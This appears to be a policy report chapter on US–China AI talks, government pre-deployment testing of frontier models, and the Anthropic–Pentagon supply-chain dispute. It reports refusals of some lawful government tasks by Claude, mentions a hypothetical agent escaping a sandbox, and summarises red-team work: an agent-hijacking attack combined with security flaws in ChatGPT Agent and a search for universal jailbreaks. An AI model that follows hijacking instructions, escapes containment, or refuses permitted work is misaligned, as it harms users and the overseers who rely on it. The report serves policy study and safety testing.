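Around the time of the Geneva meeting, American and Chinese experts with close government ties met in Thailand for another round of an existing series of unofficial talks. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) described these talks as better planned and deeper than the official ones.

### One sentence on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met again in Lima in November 2024. Both affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

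In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American officials traced the history of the pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions. In 2021, a US commission on AI recommended limits on the technology's role in those decisions. Chris McGuire, then at the White House, suggested a similar pledge that year and remembers Defense Department colleagues wondering why anyone would do otherwise. The government's 2022 nuclear review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France adopted versions of the pledge. Pranay Vaddi, who oversaw arms control at the White House, said the United States then spent a couple of years seeking a similar statement from China.

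The sentence from Lima is narrower than the American promise because it covers the decision to launch but not the information behind it. Either country could therefore let AI judge whether a missile is on its way. McGuire wants to keep that freedom because he expects AI to greatly improve early warning. But the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 came from warning systems, and a president who keeps full control of the decision can still act on a false report.

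Vaddi would not call the result an agreement, but he considers it a success in this field when both governments' accounts of a meeting contain the same sentence. MacCarthy and Schonander go further and argue that each side would have kept humans in control anyway, so only the timing and setting of the announcement were left to negotiate. If they are right, the statement required neither government to give anything up and revealed little about its intentions. It did show that Beijing was willing to endorse a sentence about nuclear policy, which McGuire says is rare.

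Several people have claimed some of the credit for the statement. Kahl pointed out that the Brookings–Tsinghua experts had agreed on human control before the presidents endorsed it. A newsletter article, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, treats the statement as a product of the Geneva meeting. Vaddi's chronology casts doubt on the article's account, since Washington had been trying to persuade Beijing well before Geneva. The American pledge originated separately in Washington, so if the unofficial talks had any influence, it was probably in Beijing, where outsiders can't easily check.

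### The gap of 2025 and the Beijing summit

The governments held no formal talks on AI risks in 2025, but the experts kept meeting. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams met in Munich less than a month after Trump's inauguration, and Brookings' president and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, gave speeches. That October, participants in a separate unofficial dialogue on the digital economy discussed AI and proposals for more contact between the governments, according to their consensus agreement (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025). Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, the same month. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS writes in Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, that both sides said afterwards they would pursue cooperation on AI. The governments agreed to a dialogue more than six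 months later.

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Chinese officials at first suspected hype or a pretext for denying China access, according to Lizzi Lee, a specialist on the Chinese economy, in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. They then began to worry that American companies would hold powerful hacking tools while Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure stayed exposed. While the Treasury was preparing Trump's visit to Beijing, its officials signalled that the presidents would discuss AI threats from non-state actors, according to Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI*.

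Trump was in Beijing from 13 to 15 May. In interviews collected in the Fudan analysis, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest American account of the AI discussion. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun gave the Chinese account, and his remarks appear in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) and The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026).

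| | Bessent | Guo |
|---|---|---|
| When and how | Television interview during the visit | Answer to a question at a briefing on 19 May |
| What the two sides would do | "Set up a protocol" on best practices | Hold a dialogue between the two governments |
| Purpose | Keep powerful models from non-state actors | Promote AI's development and improve its governance |
| Start | Possibly within four to eight weeks | No date given |
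| Rest of the world | The US would spread its own best practices and values | AI should serve the "common welfare of the international community" |

The accounts agree on little except that the governments will talk. Bessent's protocol is aimed at criminals and terrorists, so it doesn't require either government to change what it does with its own models. Guo's wording is broad enough to include almost anything, and it mentions development alongside governance, which lets Beijing raise American chip controls. Such differences were not limited to AI. According to Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), the two governments were still largely keeping to their own interpretations of the summit's deals a week after the visit.

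Neither government said whether developers would attend. Edelman, speaking about United Nations talks, noted that "intergovernmental" generally means companies and civil society are not invited. If the word means the same here, the people who hold the logs of an AI incident would be excluded unless their government brought them as advisers.

Bessent's eight weeks ended around the second week of July, but on 23 July Sheehan (2026) still called the dialogue "upcoming" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that China was considering sending Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest body. They advise Washington to match his seniority and also bring technical experts, since a meeting between a politician and a team of engineers would repeat the mistake of Geneva.

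### Subjects that rivals can discuss

Hass's complaint about Geneva was that nobody had settled what to talk about. Researchers have tried two ways of finding suitable subjects.

One way to choose topics for US–China talks is to look for concerns the two countries already share. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) analyses over 40 policy and corporate governance documents from the United States and China in their original languages. It classifies the risks each document names and the remedies it proposes, using categories adapted from an archive of AI laws and policies. The two countries' documents overlap in their concern about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems, their support for consulting many different groups, and the idea that AI can itself improve safety.

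This method finds subjects that are safe to raise, but they may not be the ones that most need discussion. A government has little reason to publish its fears about losing control of a military system. Two documents can also use the same phrase for different things, as the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary found. Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" because otherwise each country could use the phrase to justify a different degree of autonomy for its machines.

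*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) reviewed why rivals have worked together on strategic technologies before and compared the risks of cooperating in four areas of AI safety research. Joint work might advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival in particular, expose sensitive information, or give a participant an opportunity to do harm. The paper found the least risk in verification, meaning methods for checking what another party is doing with AI, and in shared protocols, such as agreed procedures for safe development. It found more risk in testing whether a model can help build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, because such tests involve information that bears on national security.

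Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, would nevertheless include testing. He thinks exchanging ways to test for dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to evade human control, could be among the most valuable results of the dialogue. He accepts that learning to test for a capability can come close to learning to build it. He would therefore weigh the gain in safety against the gain in capability, and thinks a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would be worth sharing even with an adversary. Nobody can measure safety and capability in this way, so officials would have to guess. If they found the risk too high, Sheehan would have them discuss only general approaches to testing.

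Sheehan calls his proposal "AI safety in parallel". Each government would reduce risks for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and would use the talks to learn and to explain itself. For example, American officials could study China's system for registering and testing models without copying its censorship. He thinks a long conversation shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, though he doesn't expect the Americans to believe a Chinese official who claims to take it "very seriously". This is plausible, since expertise is harder to fake than good intentions. But the Americans can't learn from such a conversation whether the experts they meet have any influence over the people building the systems.

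### Caution in Washington and Beijing

US officials mainly fear giving away their country's lead in AI. Trump has warned that broad restraints on AI could give China an advantage. Before the Beijing summit, his science office accused foreign actors, mostly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy the abilities of American models by training their own models on the outputs. An official who believes this will hesitate to describe how an American developer tests or protects its systems.

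China's government suspects that talk of AI safety is a cover for technology controls, and argues that safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University offered to exchange incident reports and testing methods, but said China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. Some American proposals give Beijing grounds for suspicion. McGuire, for instance, wants the dialogue to aim for agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that pressure on China to restrict its open models, which anyone can download and modify, would also look like an attempt to slow a competitor.

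The two sides' analysts disagree most sharply about chips. Sheehan would walk away from the dialogue if Chinese officials only wanted to trade safety measures for looser export controls, because he doubts that a government would carry out such measures properly as a concession. MacCarthy and Schonander would also keep export controls out of the talks. The Fudan analysis treats the chip issue as the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity about AI. Chinese negotiators who share that view will raise chips whether or not they are on the agenda. Tsinghua CISS has criticised Beijing for publishing no clear agenda of its own, which has left the Americans to propose many of the topics.

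Bessent said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that China was interested in the talks for the same reason. He described the Chinese as "substantially behind".

The Fudan analysis disputes the size of the lead. It cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 on Arena, a ranking based on which answers users prefer. It also cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January that leading Chinese models were a matter of months behind. These figures are weaker evidence against Bessent than they look, because the ranking predates the announcement of Mythos and users' preferences are a poor measure of a model's ability to break into networks. The analysis also reports that private investment in AI is about 23 times higher in the United States than in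 China.

A bigger problem for Bessent's explanation is that the United States was ahead both when the governments talked and when they didn't, so its lead can't explain why contact stopped and started. Brookings described a "notable" American lead in April 2024, just before the Geneva meeting, and the United States was still ahead in 2025, when the governments held no talks. Bessent also had a reason to cite the lead, because an American official who negotiates with China has to reassure critics at home that he is doing so from a position of strength.

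Lee's account supports a narrower version of the claim. Beijing became more interested after the appearance of Mythos, an American model that China could not use and might not be able to defend against. On that reading, the interest came from one particular danger and could fade if Chinese developers built a comparable model. Washington would then have more reason to be afraid, since American hospitals and power grids would face a Chinese model of the same kind.

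## Voluntary agreements between developers and state testing bodies, 2023 to mid-2026

Developers were already showing unreleased models to the American and British governments while American and Chinese officials struggled to arrange a second meeting. No statute in either country required them to. The practice grew out of promises made in 2023, which were worded so loosely that people still disagree about whether the companies kept them.

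### The White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and one another. They intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

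*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the companies' eight commitments, and none in that summary plainly gives government testers access to a model. But in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute (later renamed CAISI) says the companies agreed to provide their newest models before deployment, chiefly so that officials could test for national security dangers.

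Wang and colleagues broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Every company got credit for joining a forum for sharing information, because all 16 belonged to a consortium that the US institute had set up. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements they signed 13 months after the White House announcement.

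These scores may be too low, because a company that briefed officials privately and published nothing about it would get no credit. The companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments. The paper's criticism that the White House created no way to monitor the promises is harder to dispute. Without monitoring, neither officials nor the public could readily tell whether a company that published nothing was keeping its promises.

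### What London asked for

The British government sought access to developers' models from the start. In May 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and each agreed to let British officials test models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). In June, Sunak announced that the companies would give "early or priority access", a phrase his staff had negotiated with them without settling what it meant.

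The officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who has them can copy. The companies refused because they had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from theft, and because handing them over would lead other governments to ask for the same. The officials dropped the request after realising they could run their tests through a chat interface.

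Snooping remained a problem, because if the tests ran on a company's computers, its staff could watch them and adjust the model to pass. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the government's tests or make individual testers identify themselves. This protected the government, as the receiver of the information, from the companies supplying it, whereas the usual worry about an incident channel is the reverse. The agreement also made developers more dependent on the testers to tell them when a test went wrong. In August 2026 the UK institute told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the scope of a cyber test begun nine days earlier.

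At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Rishi Sunak announced that "like-minded governments and AI companies" would work together to test new models before release (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). He did not name the companies or say which models they would submit. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, his government also said that the UK's new AI Safety Institute would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one.

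A few months later Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute a model before release, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, relayed the report. By January 2025, TIME reported that the institute had tested at least three models before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic released its model in June 2024 and OpenAI released o1 later that year, so both accounts may be right if the two companies were slow to start giving the institute access.

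Google itself later drew complaints over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released in March 2025. In a letter that August, 60 UK lawmakers accused the company of breaking an AI safety pledge. A spokesperson eventually told TIME that Google had shared the model with the UK institute, but TIME confirmed that the institute had not received it before deployment, as *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* reports.

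### The American agreements

In August 2024 the US institute signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, an announcement from the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, and that the two sides would study how to measure and reduce the risks. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* notes that this went further than the 2023 commitments because the government could now examine the models itself.

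*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the memoranda were not legally binding. NIST's announcement gives no rules for handling trade secrets, no penalty for withholding a model and no procedure for ending the arrangement. Either side could presumably have stopped cooperating at any time, though a company that did so would have lost free expert testing and attracted some bad publicity.

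The American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to work together. MeriTalk reported that the British institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and passed the results to the American institute. The American institute therefore received the results two months before it had its own agreement with the model's American developer, Anthropic.

The political climate changed in 2025. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI, and Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. In the same week as Vance's speech, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute, and Fortune (2025) wrote that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, sounded very similar to Vance. The US Commerce Department renamed its institute CAISI in June, and both bodies continued testing under their new names.

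The following month, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites and software for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's staff had early access to learn how the product worked, then attacked the released version. They found two security flaws but at first thought other protections made them useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which tricks an agent into following an attacker's instructions. The combination worked about half the time, letting the attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

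In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had also renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that evaluators could measure capabilities that safeguards might otherwise hide. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements supported testing in classified settings.

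NIST says one purpose of the agreements is to gain a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition." American developers may not object to this purpose, but it would give a foreign company reason to hesitate before showing CAISI a model.

### The June 2026 order

In May 2026 the White House withdrew an executive order on advanced models after technology executives had already gathered for the signing, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). The draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14. The version Trump signed on 2 June allowed 30. It also added the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, to the officials consulted (BGR Group, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

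The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs officials to develop classified tests of how well models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it authorises no compulsory licence or permit. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) gives 1 August as the deadline for designing the scheme.

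CAISI had already been doing pre-deployment tests for the Trump administration before the order, although Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as the administration's first direct engagement with such testing. The NSA's role is the larger change, but another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), noted that the order may build on CAISI's existing evaluations.

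Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* compares the new order with President Biden's order of October 2023, which took a different approach.

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Models covered | Those trained with very large amounts of computing power | Those the NSA judges to have advanced cyber capabilities |
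| What the government receives | Notice of training and the developer's own safety test results | Access to the model |
| Timing of first contact | Before training | During development, if the developer asks |

Officials under Biden had a right to developers' paperwork, while officials under Trump can examine the model itself if the developer agrees. Access to the model is more informative when developers grant it, but the right to paperwork made it harder for them to disclose nothing.

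Neither order would have helped the hospital in country B much. The 2026 scheme prepares for a model's release, but the agent in that example escaped during an internal test, perhaps months before its developer planned a release.

The order also calls for confidentiality and intellectual-property safeguards when a developer submits a model, but offers none to a developer that reports an accident. Another section directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. An accidental escape would probably not qualify, since the main American hacking statute requires intent, but a cautious lawyer might still advise the company to wait before reporting one. A developer would need a separate agreement to enforce even the promised confidentiality, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

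### A British test of an American company's safeguards

The UK institute has unusual access to models, even though it has no regulatory power and most of the developers it tests are American. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), in April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

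OpenAI's 2025 account describes one such collaboration in detail. From May to August that year, the institute tested the company's safeguards against people using its models to make biological weapons.

1. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased versions of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, and models with some of their restrictions removed. It let them read the reasoning of the models that monitor users, and stopped its enforcement system from banning their accounts.
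2. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that get past the safeguards on a wide range of forbidden requests.
3. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some described configuration errors that let harmful material in or out without alerting the moderation system.
4. OpenAI corrected the product's settings, changed how it enforced its policies, and retrained some of the classifiers that detect misuse.
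5. The testers attacked the revised system, and the cycle began again. The two teams met roughly once a week while OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

By the end, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they succeeded.

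This account of a success comes from the company itself and doesn't include the number of flaws that remained. The improvement also didn't rule out flaws in later models or in safeguards against other dangers. The New York Times reported that in 2026 the institute's red team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

The case shows that a developer can work more closely with a foreign government than the law would suggest. Britain had advantages that a rival state would lack. It is an American ally, its testers had worked with these companies for two years, and it had little power to punish what it found. OpenAI described its partners as "allied governments", and Sunak had similarly called his "like-minded".

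No Chinese developer is publicly known to have a comparable agreement with CAISI or the UK institute. Foreign testers can still examine Chinese models that anyone may download. In 2025, CAISI ran DeepSeek models on its own servers to evaluate them. Testers don't need the developer's permission to do this, but they also don't get early access, internal documents or an engineer to contact when something goes wrong.

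### The international network

The UK institute formed partnerships with the US institute and with Singapore's government when it opened, as *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* records. A wider group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They came to work on research, on methods for testing models, and on sharing what they knew with other countries, according to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*

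The network ran a pilot joint test that month on Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone could download. *Looking ahead* (2025), a paper on cooperation between the UK institute and the EU's AI Office, cites the test as a precedent. Using a public model was a sensible way to practise, since nobody had to decide which governments could see a company's secrets, but it meant the exercise couldn't show how the members would handle an unreleased model or an urgent warning.

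In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names.

China is not a member, although it has its own testing institute. Digital Watch notes that the first institutes set out to protect national security and reinforce democratic values, and a body with those aims would have had difficulty admitting Beijing. As a result, American and Chinese testers don't have the routine contact that American and British testers do. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, warns that developers could face overlapping and contradictory tests if every government invents its own. Joint exercises should reduce that problem among members, but would do nothing about differences between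 their methods and China's.

### What the companies tell one another

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its director is Chris Meserole, who earlier helped start the Brookings–Tsinghua talks.

In March 2025 all six companies signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

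- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats, such as people trying to steal or manipulate a model
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build a biological weapon or acting without human control

Only members of the Frontier Model Forum receive the information that other members share. They may use it for safety and security work, such as improving safeguards or preparing for incidents, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum's lawyers also had to make sure that competitors could exchange secrets without breaking antitrust law. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 members had shared information about security flaws and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum planned to try the arrangement with other developers first and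 to build channels to governments "as needed".

The Forum's 2026 brief distinguishes this kind of sharing from incident reporting. Companies share information continually, in several directions and usually by choice. An incident report goes from a company to an authority after a defined event, generally because a rule requires it. The brief warns against letting sharing trigger incident reporting. If a company must file an official report whenever it mentions a near miss to its peers, it will mention fewer near misses.

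That is probably true, and it suits the companies well. An engineer in A who knew of an escaped agent could warn five competitors under the agreement, and they might check their own sandboxes that afternoon, but the agreement provides no way to get the warning to the hospital.

### Who chooses what the government sees

Speed is the strongest point in favour of voluntary access. OpenAI closed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within a day of hearing about them, and Britain was testing unreleased models before it had drafted a law on the subject. Meserole made a similar argument to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He urged Congress to strengthen existing channels, including those between developers and CAISI, because building on established relationships would be faster than creating new institutions. He also wanted clearer rules on what companies may share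 under antitrust and export-control law, and on when the government might have to publish what they tell it.

Supporters also expect companies to be more candid with a tester that can't fine them. The British work partly supports this, since OpenAI handed over internal material it would probably have fought to keep from a regulator. Government testers bring knowledge in return. Jack Clark of Anthropic told CEPA that outside testing is an important part of the field, and state institutes have national security information that developers lack.

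Critics reply that the developer still decides which model to submit, when to submit it, and how much background information to provide. The UK institute's researchers do not learn how companies train their models. *Safety first?*, from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argues that testers can hardly judge whether a model has unforeseen abilities without knowing what it learned from. Many of the evaluators interviewed for it thought that current tests served companies better than the public or regulators. Al-Sayed doubts that an incident channel can work without regulation, and adds that some of the 2026 break-ins became known only because companies reported themselves.

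Companies may also have a political motive for supporting voluntary testing. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) describes their enthusiasm for testing as part of a wider effort to avoid strict American and British rules. A company with that motive could still be candid with testers, but it would have less reason to show them anything that might persuade a legislature to act.

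The disclosure models discussed earlier imply that a company that submits no AI models for testing should lose credibility once others submit theirs. That pressure depends on outsiders knowing which companies have submitted nothing. The UK institute often does not disclose its results or whether a company acted on them. CAISI announced that it had done more than 40 evaluations but did not list the models it evaluated.

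Governments could fix part of this without giving up candour, by publishing the date each model reached the testers and keeping the findings secret. Wang and colleagues propose something similar for future commitments, in which companies would report after six months on what they had done to keep each one. Publishing dates would have exposed Google's delay over Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. It would be less useful for accidents, because outsiders know when a company releases a model but may not know that an agent has escaped.

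## Disputes that cut off contact in the first half of 2026

Anthropic was one of the first two developers to give CAISI access to unreleased models. In the first half of 2026, it had two public disputes with other parts of the same government. The first was with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, over what the military could do with Anthropic's AI model, Claude. In the second, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny foreigners access to its two newest models.

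### Two limits on Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes a relationship that went well at first. The defence department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human.

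In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on its AI platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged contract drafts by email. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. He offered to help the department move to another supplier. He also described in his emails how the models fail in unusual cases, information that a safety channel would carry.

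On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later noted that the threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential to national security.

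Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for some. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing "I think we are very close here", but the talks failed. Officials normally reserve this designation for companies tied to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic was the first American company to receive it publicly, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster.

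### The case for the department

The government mainly argues that elected leaders answer for how the country fights, within limits set by Congress and the courts. In its view, a supplier that adds its own limits takes part of that decision away from them. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers, none of which would hold a veto over it.

Officials also worried about reliability. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the department, reports that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic developed a version for national security work but kept its two restrictions. A commander planning an operation would have to guess whether the software would refuse a lawful task.

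In his written risk assessment, Michael added that AI models are opaque, so a supplier could alter a new version in ways that are hard to detect. In November he pointed out that the department's supply chain consists largely of weapons developers, and that Anthropic's terms barred them from using Claude to develop weapons (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the danger is a supplier of essential software keeping control over lawful military uses.

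### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic answers that the department accepted both restrictions for two years, praised Claude and gave the company high security clearances. Anthropic can't see what the department asks Claude, and it can't change or shut down a model after delivery. The department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it.

The company also distinguishes losing a customer from being blacklisted. Its lawyer told the appeals court that a department dissatisfied with Claude could choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Hegseth's announcement went much further, requiring a company that made army uniforms to stop using Claude in its accounts department. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company expected to lose billions of dollars in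 revenue in 2026 if the measures stood.

Anthropic argues that if the government can do this to a supplier that states its limits openly, it can do the same to any contractor whose views it dislikes.

### Two laws and two rulings

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March.

Judge Lin in San Francisco suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The law at issue defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. By the August ruling, the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. Lin found that officials had punished the company for criticising them in public, without first giving it a chance to respond. She also found that Michael had written the risk assessment while negotiating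 the contract, although the department's rules assign the assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Her ruling leaves the department free to choose another supplier.

The second law is broader because it covers "any person" who might disrupt or manipulate the technology. In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under that law. The judges did not want to manage how the department obtained AI during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

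On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing authorised work (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covers (Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

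The rulings can partly coexist because the laws differ and the judges looked at different stages of the software's life. Lin emphasised that Anthropic can't access a model it has delivered, while Katsas emphasised that it trains restrictions into Claude before delivery. Both can be true, since a company with no access to the current model can still train the next one to refuse more. But the rulings conflict on motive. Lin found retaliation for speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought the department had acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms.

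Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably agree to the request, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but other agencies can use it.

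### The contacts that continued

Within days of Trump's announcement, the Treasury, the State Department and offices of the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, moved to drop Anthropic's products. In the same period, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, sent Anthropic stop-work orders. If any of that work was safety testing, a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons had interrupted it.

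CAISI and Anthropic kept a renegotiated version of their testing agreement. Contact over Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws, grew during the dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before it let anyone outside the company use the model. On 17 April, ten days after the public announcement, Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. According to news reports in the court record, NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) were beginning to use Mythos. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, whose headquarters was removing another Anthropic model at the time.

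Michael explained the difference in May by calling Mythos "a separate national security moment" for the whole government to handle. Lin thought such cooperation was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. But officials could distrust a supplier and still think it riskier to ignore its model, especially if the model could find flaws in their own networks. Lin's order of 26 March had suspended the government-wide ban before the April talks, so Mythos may not be the only reason contact stayed open.

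### The June order

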